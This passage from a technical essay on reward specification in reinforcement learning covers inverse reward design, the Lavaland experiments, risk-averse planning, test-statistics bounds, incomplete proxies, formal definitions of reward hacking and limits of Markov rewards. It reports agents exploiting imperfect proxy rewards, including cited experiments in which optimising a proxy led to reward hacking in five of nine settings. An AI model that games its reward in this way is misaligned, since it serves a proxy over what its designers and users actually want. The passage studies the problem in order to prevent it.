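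The theorem shows that such a function can exist, but not that engineers are likely to write one. Anyone who read the second function would notice that it gives 8 points for skidding. The theorem also assumes that the reward depends on an action's outcome, and that the evidence is behaviour or something derived from it. Comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons, with a known pattern of human error, would determine the reward for every transition possible in the test environment, but not for impossible ones, such as stepping onto lava on a map that has none.

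More varied environments can help a lot. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an expert's behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that this takes at least two environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that the constant is harmless as long as runs cannot end early.

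These positive results need very good data. Cao and colleagues assume an expert who sometimes takes inferior actions, at rates that reveal exactly how inferior they are. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of failure when the expert is only approximately optimal. The example has two states, one worth 1 point per step. Actions have no effect on the next state in one training environment and very little in the other, so almost any policy is close to the best. A learned reward function fits both environments nearly perfectly, but optimizing it loses about 4.81 points of return in a third environment, where one action keeps the system in the good state and the other takes it out.

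The variety of test scenes can matter more than their number, because ten thousand similar scenes may rule out fewer wrong rewards than a few that force different trade-offs.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If several reward functions are consistent with the tests, the robot could consider all of them when it plans, instead of optimising only the one the designer wrote. *Inverse reward design* takes this approach. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward, and assumes the designer chose it to work in the test environments.

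The method starts with a model of the designer, called the *observation model*:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \,\big]\Big)$$

As before, $\tilde{w}$ stands for the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ for the true weights and $\xi$ for a run. The other symbols are:

- $\tilde{M}$ is the environment the designer had in mind and tested.
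- $\phi(\xi)$ lists the feature counts of a run, such as its steps on each terrain, so $w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)$ is the run's true return.
- $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})$ is the probability that a robot optimising $\tilde{w}$ in $\tilde{M}$ makes the run $\xi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over those runs.
- $\beta$ measures the designer's reliability. At 0 the designer picks weights at random, and at very high values almost always picks the best ones.

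The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its total over all the weights the designer could have written gives a probability. The designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour in the test environment that scores well under the true reward.

Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence into a probability for each explanation, then gives the *posterior*. This is how likely each candidate $w$ is to be the true reward, given what the designer wrote:

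$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}\big)}{\tilde{Z}(w)} \, P(w), \qquad \tilde{Z}(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}_{w'}\big)\, dw'$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average feature count of a robot that optimises the written weights in the test environment, and $\tilde{\phi}_{w'}$ is the same average for other weights $w'$ the designer might have written. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ is the total over all those alternatives. $P(w)$ is the *prior*, the probability of each candidate before anyone looks at the written reward.

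Suppose the test map has a 6-step route with 4 steps on grass and an 8-step route with none. The designer writes a penalty of 1 for each step and another 1 for each step on grass, so the robot takes the longer route (−8 against −10). Let the true grass weight be either −1 or 0, with equal prior probability, and suppose these were also the designer's only options. Set $\beta$ to 1, and assume that the robot always takes the best route. The probability that the designer would write −1 is then

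$$\frac{e^{-8}}{e^{-8} + e^{-10}} \approx 0.88 \;\text{ if the truth is } -1, \qquad \frac{e^{-8}}{e^{-8} + e^{-6}} \approx 0.12 \;\text{ if the truth is } 0$$

Reading the reward therefore raises the robot's confidence in the grass penalty from 50% to 88%.

The same calculation can be done for lava, with candidate weights of 0 and −50. The map has no lava, so the robot takes the 8-step route whichever lava weight the designer writes, and the route's true return is −8 under both candidates. The written weight is therefore 50% likely under either candidate, and the posterior stays at 50–50. Although the robot learned about grass, it learns nothing about lava, even if the designer explicitly wrote a lava weight of 0.

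On larger problems nobody can compute the posterior exactly, because computing $\tilde{Z}$ requires a separate plan for every reward function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral in $\tilde{Z}$ with a sum over a random sample of weights. The other treats the trained robot's behaviour on the test map as $\beta$ expert demonstrations and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to them.

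### Planning for the worst candidate

If the robot chooses the path with the highest average return over all the candidates, it will behave as if the average weights were correct, and its uncertainty will have no effect. Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be −50 or +48. The average is −1, so crossing scores −7 and the detour scores −9. The robot therefore crosses, despite an even chance that the true weight is −50.

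*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small simulation of this problem. The software is given the reward of every tile on a grid except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When it plans with the mean reward, it estimates the value of the route over the unknown tile at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2, so it crosses the tile. When it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of the direct route drops to 2.7, so it goes around.

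*Risk-averse planning* is the general name for methods that count uncertainty against an option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample $W$ of weights from the posterior and choose the run with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \; \min_{w \in W} \; w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

If the sample contains lava weights of 0 and −50, the worst case is −105 for the straight path and −9 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

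In a preliminary comparison, the method worked much better when the robot took the worst case separately at each step rather than once for the whole run. The proposed explanation is that a small sample may contain one reward function that gives lava a low reward and another that gives some other unknown terrain a low reward, but none that does both. A single worst case for the whole run would then miss one of the dangers.

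Worst cases also depend on where the designer sets the reward's zero point. If one option has a zero for every feature, its return is 0 under every candidate reward, so a robot that plans for the worst case will choose it unless the alternative is better under all the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average feature count from the test environment worked best. With it, a robot in an unfamiliar place falls back on behaviour similar to what the designer had approved.

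Engineers can also compare losses, which don't depend on where the zero is. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure how much each choice would lose, compared with the best choice, under every reward function that fits the evidence. If the lava weight is 0, the detour loses 4 points and crossing loses nothing. If it is −50, the detour loses nothing and crossing loses 96. The detour therefore has the smaller worst-case loss, at 4. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the task. When it is too high, no policy has an acceptable guarantee, and the engineer must gather more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

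### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then had to cross new maps with 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. For each of four conditions, the researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

| Condition | What the reward function uses | Why lava is a problem |
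|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The designer's map puts no constraint on the lava weight |
| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 measurements of each cell | The designer fitted the reward to 1,000 examples, none of them lava |
| Classifier | The output of a program that sorts cells into dirt, grass and target | The program has no category for lava |

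In the first two conditions, the researchers picked the designer's weights at random. In the other two, the designer wanted to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist.

The robot that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than the robot that took the written reward literally. With raw observations, the improvement was about as clear as in the first two conditions, even though the robot had no lava indicator. The researchers give no exact rates in the text but show the results in a bar chart. Its scale runs to 40% of runs for the first two conditions and 80% for the other two.

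All the methods did much worse with the classifier. It assigns each lava cell to one of three familiar categories before the robot plans, which discards the uncertainty the robot could have used to recognize the danger. A single lava cell mislabelled as the target can be enough to attract the robot. For example, if a map has five lava cells and each has an independent one-in-three chance of being labelled as the target, the chance that at least one is mislabelled this way is $1 - (2/3)^5$, or 87%.

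The experiments show that the idea can work, but the tests are far less complex than what a real robot would face. One reviewer for NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, called the environments simple toys and wanted a real-world problem with a reward written by a person. The researchers also chose their planning method by comparing several versions on the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, so the results in those two conditions probably look somewhat better than they would on a new problem.

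### The price of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids things that are harmless or useful. If the unknown patch is fallen leaves instead of lava, the robot still walks 9 steps instead of 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. A robot that meets something new on every route may have no acceptable plan. If its starting position is the reference point, it tends to stay there, which may be fine in a garden but not on a motorway.

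How much an agent loses by being cautious depends on its surroundings. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) compared a risk-averse navigation method with alternatives in three scenarios. The risk-averse method took significantly less risk in all three, and its path was significantly longer in only one, where it went round some mud. Each method had only five runs per scenario, so the comparison could easily have missed small differences in path length. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) measures this loss directly, as the return of the best plan minus the return of the cautious one.

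Risk-averse planning also works only if the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward. On maps without lava, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior, and another NIPS reviewer asked where the prior should come from. If the designer considers only lava weights between −1 and 1, the worst case for crossing is −7. That is still better than −9, so even the most cautious robot walks into the lava. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how bad an unknown thing could be, which is part of specifying the reward.

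The form of the reward can cause the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would penalise lava and treat everything else correctly. They also assume that designers make simple random errors, but real designers may repeat the same mistake.

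Mindermann and colleagues raise a different objection, that inverse reward design leaves the uncertainty unresolved. In the flight example, it correctly treats the overnight penalty as unknown but cannot determine what the penalty should be. They propose asking the designer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect follow-up questions to be essential.

### What ten thousand clean scenes are worth

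Real test sets are much larger than a single map, and a large random sample will contain some rare situations. Statistics can put a limit on the failures that remain, whatever their cause. Suppose the system fails in a proportion $p$ of scenes, and the engineer tests $n$ scenes drawn independently from the same mix that the system will meet after release. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

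$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ test scenes would be less than 5%. An engineer who sees no failures in 10,000 scenes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 failures per million scenes.

This is an upper limit, and the actual rate may be much lower. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common estimate that initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n_f$ failures in $n$ trials, the estimate is $(n_f + 1)/(n + 2)$, or about 100 per million after 10,000 scenes without a failure.

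The required amount of testing becomes enormous for very rare accidents. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) puts the rate of fatal accidents caused by human drivers at roughly one per 250 million kilometres. By the same formula, a car would have to drive about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

Engineers can reduce the distance if they have other good evidence that the car is safe. The method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts from the engineers' stated confidence, before road testing, that the car meets its safety target, and assumes the most pessimistic prior consistent with it. The result is more useful than $3/n$ if that confidence is justified, but misleading if it isn't.

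Revising the reward makes the problem worse, because the bound applies to one fixed version of the system. When a test scene exposes a failure and the engineer changes the reward, the scenes that the old version passed provide little evidence about the new one. Running the same scenes again doesn't restore the bound, since the engineer has now chosen the reward to pass them. Some statistical models predict future reliability from past failures and repairs, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that engineers cannot trust these models in advance.

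Rare environments also come in many kinds, often called the *long tail*. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of scene, each occurring once in a million scenes, and the current reward fails in 300 of these kinds. The failure rate is then 300 per million, so a test on 10,000 random scenes has a 5% chance of finding no failures. The test will include only about 10 of the 1,000 rare kinds.

Each repair in this example removes one failure per million scenes. With random testing, the first failure turns up after about 3,300 scenes on average, but finding all 300 takes about 6.3 million, even if every repair works and breaks nothing else. This is one reason the loop can take so long, and why some methods search for difficult environments instead of waiting for them to appear.

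### When the mix of environments changes

The $3/n$ bound assumes that the test scenes are independent and that the probability of failure stays the same. Scenes from a single drive share the same road, weather and traffic, so 10,000 scenes from ten drives may provide little more evidence than ten independent scenes. And the probability of failure can change after release even if the car and its reward function do not.

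To see why, divide all scenes into kinds. Let $q_k$ be the share of scenes of kind $k$, and $f_k$ the probability that the system fails in one of them. The overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_k q_k f_k$$

A test measures the failure rate for one mix of scenes. Suppose a car fails in every snowy scene and nowhere else, and on average one test scene in 10,000 has snow. Its failure rate is 100 per million, and there is a 37% chance that 10,000 random scenes will show no failure. A test with no failures in 10,000 scenes gives an upper bound of about 300 per million, at 95% confidence. That bound may be correct for the test mix, but it doesn't apply if the company launches the car in a city where 10% of scenes have snow. The failure rate there is 100,000 per million.

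An engineer who knows how far the mix of scenes can shift can still bound the failure rate, but less tightly. If no kind of scene becomes more than $c$ times as common as in testing, the failure rate can rise by a factor of at most $c$. In the example, snow became 1,000 times as common, so the new bound is 30%, which is too loose to be useful. No value of $c$ is large enough to cover something that never occurred in testing, such as lava.

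## Is a complete specification impossible, or only expensive?

An engineer can write the whole objective of chess in one line. Nobody has written a complete objective for driving or housework, and researchers give several reasons. Some are theorems, which show that leaving something out can be disastrous, that a nearly correct reward rarely comes with a guarantee, and that the usual kind of reward function cannot express certain tasks. None of these theorems proves that a complete objective for driving is impossible. The arguments that it is impossible are that people can't foresee every situation, haven't decided what they want in situations they have never faced, and disagree with one another.

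### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies reward functions that cover only some of the things people care about. It describes the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and people's utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ rules out states that would use too much. The robot's reward function is a proxy for $U$ that covers fewer than $L$ attributes, and the robot raises this proxy as far as the constraint allows.

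Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
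|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the utility rise together. Later the proxy keeps rising while the utility drops below its starting value, because the system can always gain a little more revenue by giving up whatever diversity is left.

The damage in this example is limited because the attributes are squared. Negative well-being therefore uses up resources too, so the system has no reason to push it below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as a case of their main theorem, under which utility can fall without limit, but the theorem assumes that cutting an attribute always frees resources.

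A smaller example does meet the theorem's assumptions. Let $r$ be revenue and $w$ well-being, both measured from a reference level, with $r + w \le 0$ and

$$U = 2 - e^{-r} - e^{-w}$$

Each extra unit of either one is worth less than the unit before, and each lost unit hurts more. If the proxy rewards only revenue, the system keeps trading well-being for it:

| Revenue $r$ | Well-being $w$ | Utility $U$ |
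|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −5.5 |
| 5 | −5 | −146 |
| 10 | −10 | −22,024 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete proxy eventually leads to this kind of loss under the following conditions:

- All the attributes compete for the same limited resources.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or as bad as we like.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
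- The proxy never changes, and the robot optimises it indefinitely.

The second condition usually holds when returns diminish, as in the example. If every unit of revenue and well-being were always worth the same, the system could trade one for the other forever and the utility would stay at zero. The third condition limits what the theorem implies in practice. A robot can break a particular vase only once, so leaving it out of the objective can lead to the loss of at most that vase.

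Adding a wrong term to the reward can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy is correct except that it adds a small reward, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, for reaching a stepping stone on the way there. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a long wait before it can earn anything more, so the agent gets a higher average reward by staying at the stepping stone forever. The paper's theorem covers only this constructed example.

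The remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to update the proxy while the robot is working. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

$$\text{sensitivity of } s_i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

In the recommendation example, the sensitivity for attribute $i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to reward the first two. When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and no trade between attributes can raise utility. Utility is then at its maximum of 20, so the designers should switch the optimiser off.

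The proof that such updates always help also assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world much between checks. If it can waste resources, it might destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The designers also have to know how much each attribute currently matters. The remedy therefore helps designers who can't write everything down in advance, but not those who have never thought about well-being.

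### When a nearly correct reward is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is certain never to mislead. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

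If no two policies meet this condition, the pair is *unhackable*, and improving the proxy can never make the true return worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a reward for each room.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
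| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

Some simplifications look safe only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The one in the first row fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. Cleaning the whole house with probability 1/6, and otherwise doing nothing, earns a true return of 0.5 and a proxy return of 0.33. The second policy therefore has a higher proxy return even though its true return is lower.

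The same trick works for almost any pair of reward functions. Suppose two reward functions never disagree in this way, and neither gives all policies the same score. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. Any policy $\pi$ has the same return as some mixture $\pi_\alpha$ under the first reward function and some mixture $\pi_\beta$ under the second. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than $\pi$ under one reward function and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are always equal, and the two reward functions rank all policies identically. In the cleaning example, the kitchen-only policy has $\alpha = 1/3$ under the true reward and $\beta = 0$ under the proxy, so the halfway mixture is $\pi_{1/6}$.

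This proof assumes a robot that can choose a policy at random and then stick to it, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that depend only on the current state. Considering only policies close to the best one doesn't avoid the result, because those policies still form a continuous range.

The result changes if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of their theorem, because the theorem fails when the list contains only two policies. A proxy can only rank two policies correctly, reverse them or rate them equally, so an unhackable proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or useless. The finite-list result offers little help with algorithms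 that learn by gradually adjusting the probabilities of actions.

The theorem makes it hard to guarantee that an approximate reward is safe, but it does not rule out a complete specification. The true reward is unhackable. Even a hackable proxy can be complete, because a complete specification only needs to produce the right behaviour when optimised. If the true reward is 1 for each of the three rooms, and the proxy gives 3 for the attic and 1 for each of the others, the pair is hackable. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. But the best policy under both rewards is to clean the whole house.

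Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict because it counts policies that a robot would probably never find, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

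*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition of reward hacking. It assumes a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy whose values correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy. An imperfect proxy can avoid reward hacking in this sense, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxies do, under the paper's assumptions. The guarantee is much weaker, since a car that drives no worse than people may still be far from what its designer wanted.

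### A task that no ordinary reward captures

Both of these results assume that a true reward function exists. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether one always does. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on earlier events. Nearly all reward functions that engineers write have this form.

One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. A shorter version shows why no Markov reward works. A car drives along two stretches of a private road, and may keep left on both or right on both, but must not switch. The state records only which stretch the car is on. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards on the two stretches, and suppose that both acceptable policies earn the highest possible return, $V$:

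$$r_1(\text{left}) + r_2(\text{left}) = V, \qquad r_1(\text{right}) + r_2(\text{right}) = V$$

Adding these equations and regrouping the terms gives

$$\big[r_1(\text{left}) + r_2(\text{right})\big] + \big[r_1(\text{right}) + r_2(\text{left})\big] = 2V$$

The bracketed terms are the returns of the two policies that switch sides. Neither can exceed $V$, so both must equal $V$, and the reward function gives switching the same return as staying on one side. The designer also cannot make both acceptable policies merely better than the other two, because the two pairs always have the same total return.

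Such tasks are not especially rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues picked sets of acceptable policies at random in environments with about four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of these sets. In an even smaller environment, with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions could produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the four deterministic policies. These tasks are random, though, so we can't infer from them how often people want something inexpressible.

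This limit is often easy to get round. If the state also records which side the car used on the first stretch, the designer can penalise switching. The difficulty is then knowing what to record. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that, for a known finite environment, finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, the designer has to supply the full list of acceptable policies or a ranking of behaviour.

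Another of their theorems, more relevant to the revision loop, is that a task may be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. The broken-down lorry and the long queue were a simple case of this, caused by a missing feature. Abel and colleagues show that the problem can remain even when the designer is free to assign any reward to any combination of state and action. The assumption by He and Dragan that one set of true weights covers every environment is therefore substantial.

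### The case for a complete reward

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that people can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If it is right, every goal has a complete reward function in principle. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of everything an agent has observed and done. The preferences must also cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. A Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

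| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | The designer has no view on how to trade privacy against safety |
| Transitivity | No cycles | Fast over quiet, quiet over cheap, cheap over fast |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better | A limit on average speeding |
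| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of a death, however small, for any benefit |
| Temporal indifference | A first step may weaken the preference between two continuations, but never reverse it | Keep to whichever side you started on |

The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The fifth is new, and it gives the utility of a history the form

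$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is a step $t$ followed by the history $h$, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Since $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, the first step cannot turn a worse continuation into a better one. The private road breaks this axiom, because left is the better continuation after left and the worse one after right.

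If only the first four axioms hold, a complete reward still exists, but it depends on the whole history. The designer can reward each step by the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing this may require more memory than any real machine has. The specification is therefore possible in principle but can be infeasible to compute.

Engineers do want things that break the axioms. Suppose a delivery company wants to save as much time as possible while keeping average speeding to two minutes per trip. Route A saves 5 minutes with 2 minutes of speeding, route B saves 10 with 4, and route C saves no time and has no speeding. The company prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But if the van takes C on half its trips, taking B on the other half saves an average of 5 minutes per trip and stays within the limit, while taking A saves only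 2.5. The company now prefers B to A, which breaks the independence axiom.

A Markov reward can also fail to express an attitude to risk. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If it cares enough about a predictable total, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. To do this it has to remember the first number, and a Markov reward on a state that omits that number cannot make this the best policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks of these kinds.

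An engineer who can't express a goal as a single reward can still state it another way. For example, a limit on speeding is easy to write as a constraint alongside the reward, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) presents a method for specifying behaviour through such constraints. So these counterexamples limit the form of the objective more than they limit what an engineer can specify.

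The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is the best support for the view that a complete specification is possible and only takes a lot of work. If a person's preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms, some reward function captures them, and the paper includes an efficient algorithm for constructing it from those preferences. But the designer must already have a consistent preference between every pair of possible histories, including ones nobody has imagined.

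### Situations nobody has thought about

Lawyers and economists have long faced a similar problem with contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what each party owes the other in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) notes that such contracts are routinely impossible to write, and argues that reward functions are incomplete for many of the same reasons.

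A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties presumably don't expect delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. If they added terms for these two cases, they would still have left out others. They may omit a term because they didn't think of the case, because they decided that drafting the term would cost more than it is worth, or because no court could check the facts. Engineers likewise overlook situations, run out of time, and want things that they can't measure or that no current algorithm can learn.

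Leaving something out of a reward function may even be the best choice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs in which only some of the work is measurable. Paying teachers by test scores can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, it is hard to reward a car for cooperating with other drivers but easy to reward it for speed, so a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving. People also deliberately leave contracts incomplete when they expect to know more later, and an engineer who plans to revise a reward function does the same.

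The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around one that is in the way, knowing that breaking it would bring criticism, a bill or the loss of the job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase and knocks it over.

Adding a penalty for broken vases would fix this case but not the general problem. If the boxes contained medical equipment that injured people needed urgently, nobody would care about the vase. Or the injured people might regard the vase as sacred and believe breaking it would make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all such norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that machines will have to learn how a community would judge an action, but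 they do not show how to build a machine that can do this.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" calls reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The paper argues this from experience and by analogy with contracts, but doesn't prove it, and the analogy is imperfect. Some contract terms are missing because a court couldn't verify them or because one side is hiding something, whereas an engineer writing a reward function has no court to satisfy and usually no opponent. Several of the other reasons contracts are incomplete would weaken if drafting became cheaper, but a failure to imagine a situation is harder to fix with money.

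In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave two reasons why the people who make a rule cannot settle every case in advance. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which clearly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. First, the rule's makers didn't know all the combinations of facts that might arise. Second, their aim was partly undecided. They wanted peace and quiet in the park, but had never considered how much of it they would give up for children who enjoy toy cars. When the case comes up, someone has to choose, and the choice makes the original aim more definite.

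The second reason matters most for reward functions, because engineers who have never weighed a sacred vase against urgent medical supplies may have no preference to write down. A missing preference violates the completeness axiom, which allows indifference between two options but not the absence of any judgement. If engineers only lacked information about the world, they could try to collect more and write down the preferences they already had.

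An engineer might answer by writing an objective that refers to future judgements, such as "in unforeseen cases, do what a panel of users would approve of". This nominally covers every case, but the machine still needs a way to predict or obtain the panel's verdict, and the panel may not have decided yet. Like a contract that leaves disputes to an arbitrator, this can work well, but it postpones part of the specification.

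Most cases are clear, such as whether a lorry is a vehicle, so Hart did not conclude that rules are useless. His argument shows that some cases will probably remain open, but not how many or how much harm they will do.

### People who disagree

Even people who know exactly what they want may want different things. Knox and colleagues count passengers, other road users, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators and nearby residents among the stakeholders in a self-driving car's reward function. The right weights can differ between manufacturers and between regions, so an ideal design might need many reward functions. Alternatively, a single function could take the context, such as the region, as an input and adjust the weights to match.

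Either solution handles differences between contexts, but someone still has to choose the weights within each context. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function serves a given set of stakeholders.

Voting doesn't always produce a usable answer. Suppose that three equally large groups rank three settings for a city's taxis:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
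|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Fast | Quiet | Cheap |
| Residents | Quiet | Cheap | Fast |
| Operators | Cheap | Fast | Quiet |

When two out of three groups prefer fast to quiet, two prefer quiet to cheap, and two prefer cheap to fast, the majority's preferences form a cycle. This violates transitivity, so no reward function can represent them. For the general problem, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

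Engineers can still write a reward function when people disagree about the weights, because a regulator or a company can choose them. The function may capture that choice completely and still seem wrong to people who wanted different weights.

### Tasks with a complete objective

Hart also imagined a world in which legal rules could settle everything in advance, because it had a finite number of features and people knew all the ways in which these could combine. Some tasks given to machines come close to meeting these conditions.

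In chess, the rules fix the possible positions, the legal moves and the conditions that end a game. An engineer can reward a program with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, which matches exactly what players mean by doing well. Nothing outside the board affects the result. The program may discover strategies that nobody anticipated, but winning with them still meets the objective.

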